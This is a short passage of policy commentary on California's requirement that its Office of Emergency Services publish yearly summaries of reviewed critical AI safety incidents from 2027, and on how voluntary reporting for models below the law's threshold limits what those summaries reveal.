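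From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Supporters and opponents of the law could each record in advance how many incidents they expect and how serious they will be. The summary will be less useful for judging the threshold itself, because developers are encouraged but not required to report incidents with models below it. The state may therefore be slow to find out whether smaller models are just as dangerous.
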